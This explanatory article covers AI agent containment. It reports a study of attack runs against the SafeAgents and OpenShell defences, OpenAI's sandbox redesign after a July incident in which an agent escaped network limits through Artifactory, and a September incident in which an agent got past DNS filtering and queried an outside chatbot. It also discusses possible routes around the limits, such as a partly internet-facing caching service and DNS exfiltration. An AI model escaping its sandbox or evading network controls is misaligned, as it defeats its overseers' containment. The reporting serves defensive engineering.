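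Singh and Srinivasa repeated the comparison with two existing tools. SafeAgents checks an agent's requests with a scanner and a language model, and OpenShell is a sandbox. Without restrictions, 10 of 12 attack runs caused harm. Under the strict sandbox, none of 12 did, but the sandbox again blocked the legitimate uploads. With both tools and a mediator, all the legitimate runs succeeded, but so did at least two attacks. The language model failed to return a usable verdict in five of the 12 attack runs with that setup, so the researchers did not score those runs. The mediator was part of the researchers' own test system, so the successful attacks do not show a flaw in either product.

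The zeros in these results need some caution, partly because only 12 of the 36 attack runs in the larger test caused harm even without controls, which left the sandbox fewer successful attacks to prevent. The researchers calculate that 0 in 36 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8% on the tasks they tested, and 0 in 14 with up to about 19%. They used one local model, wrote the tasks themselves and didn't let attackers adapt to the defences. The results are weak evidence about how often attacks succeed in practice, but better evidence that adding a useful component can weaken a defence, because the design explains why the mediator let the secrets through.

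### OpenAI's redesign after July

OpenAI's response to the July escape goes further than GitLab's recommendations. After taking emergency measures that month, OpenAI described a lasting redesign of its research systems in its August report, with some of the work still under way. Code from high-risk or untrusted models must run in virtual-machine sandboxes, with separate network limits at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster.

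Two layers are much stronger than one if they fail independently. If each layer wrongly allows a forbidden connection 1% of the time, two independent layers will both allow it 0.01% of the time. But if both follow the same faulty list of permitted destinations, the combined failure rate stays close to 1%.

A second firewall would have failed in this way on 9 July if it had also allowed connections to Artifactory. The most important part of the redesign is therefore the rule that supporting services must not provide a way around the limits. OpenAI says that it is isolating, restricting or replacing those services, and that technical controls prevent high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system. Other controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits or opening new routes.

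As an exception, high-risk workloads may use a service that stores copies of web content when a specific workflow needs it. Other research workloads can get permission to fetch live pages through the same service, so at least part of it must be able to contact the internet. If an agent could take over that part, it could reach the internet through the service. Running separate instances for stored and live content would remove this connection, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it does this.

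The redesign also requires researchers to get approval for some access that used to be routine. High-risk workloads that need live web pages can't run unless stored copies are good enough. These restrictions seem reasonable for hacking tests but would be excessive for most developers, whose agents need to download new packages every day.

OpenAI notes that human error, or several unrelated changes over a few weeks, can open a gap in network limits after they are set up. It is building tools that use its own models to test regularly whether the limits still hold.

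*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past DNS filtering and queried an outside chatbot. DNS filtering controls which names a program can look up, so a sandbox also needs a firewall to block connections to unlisted addresses. Lookups can also carry data out, so NVIDIA recommends sending them only to designated, trusted DNS servers.
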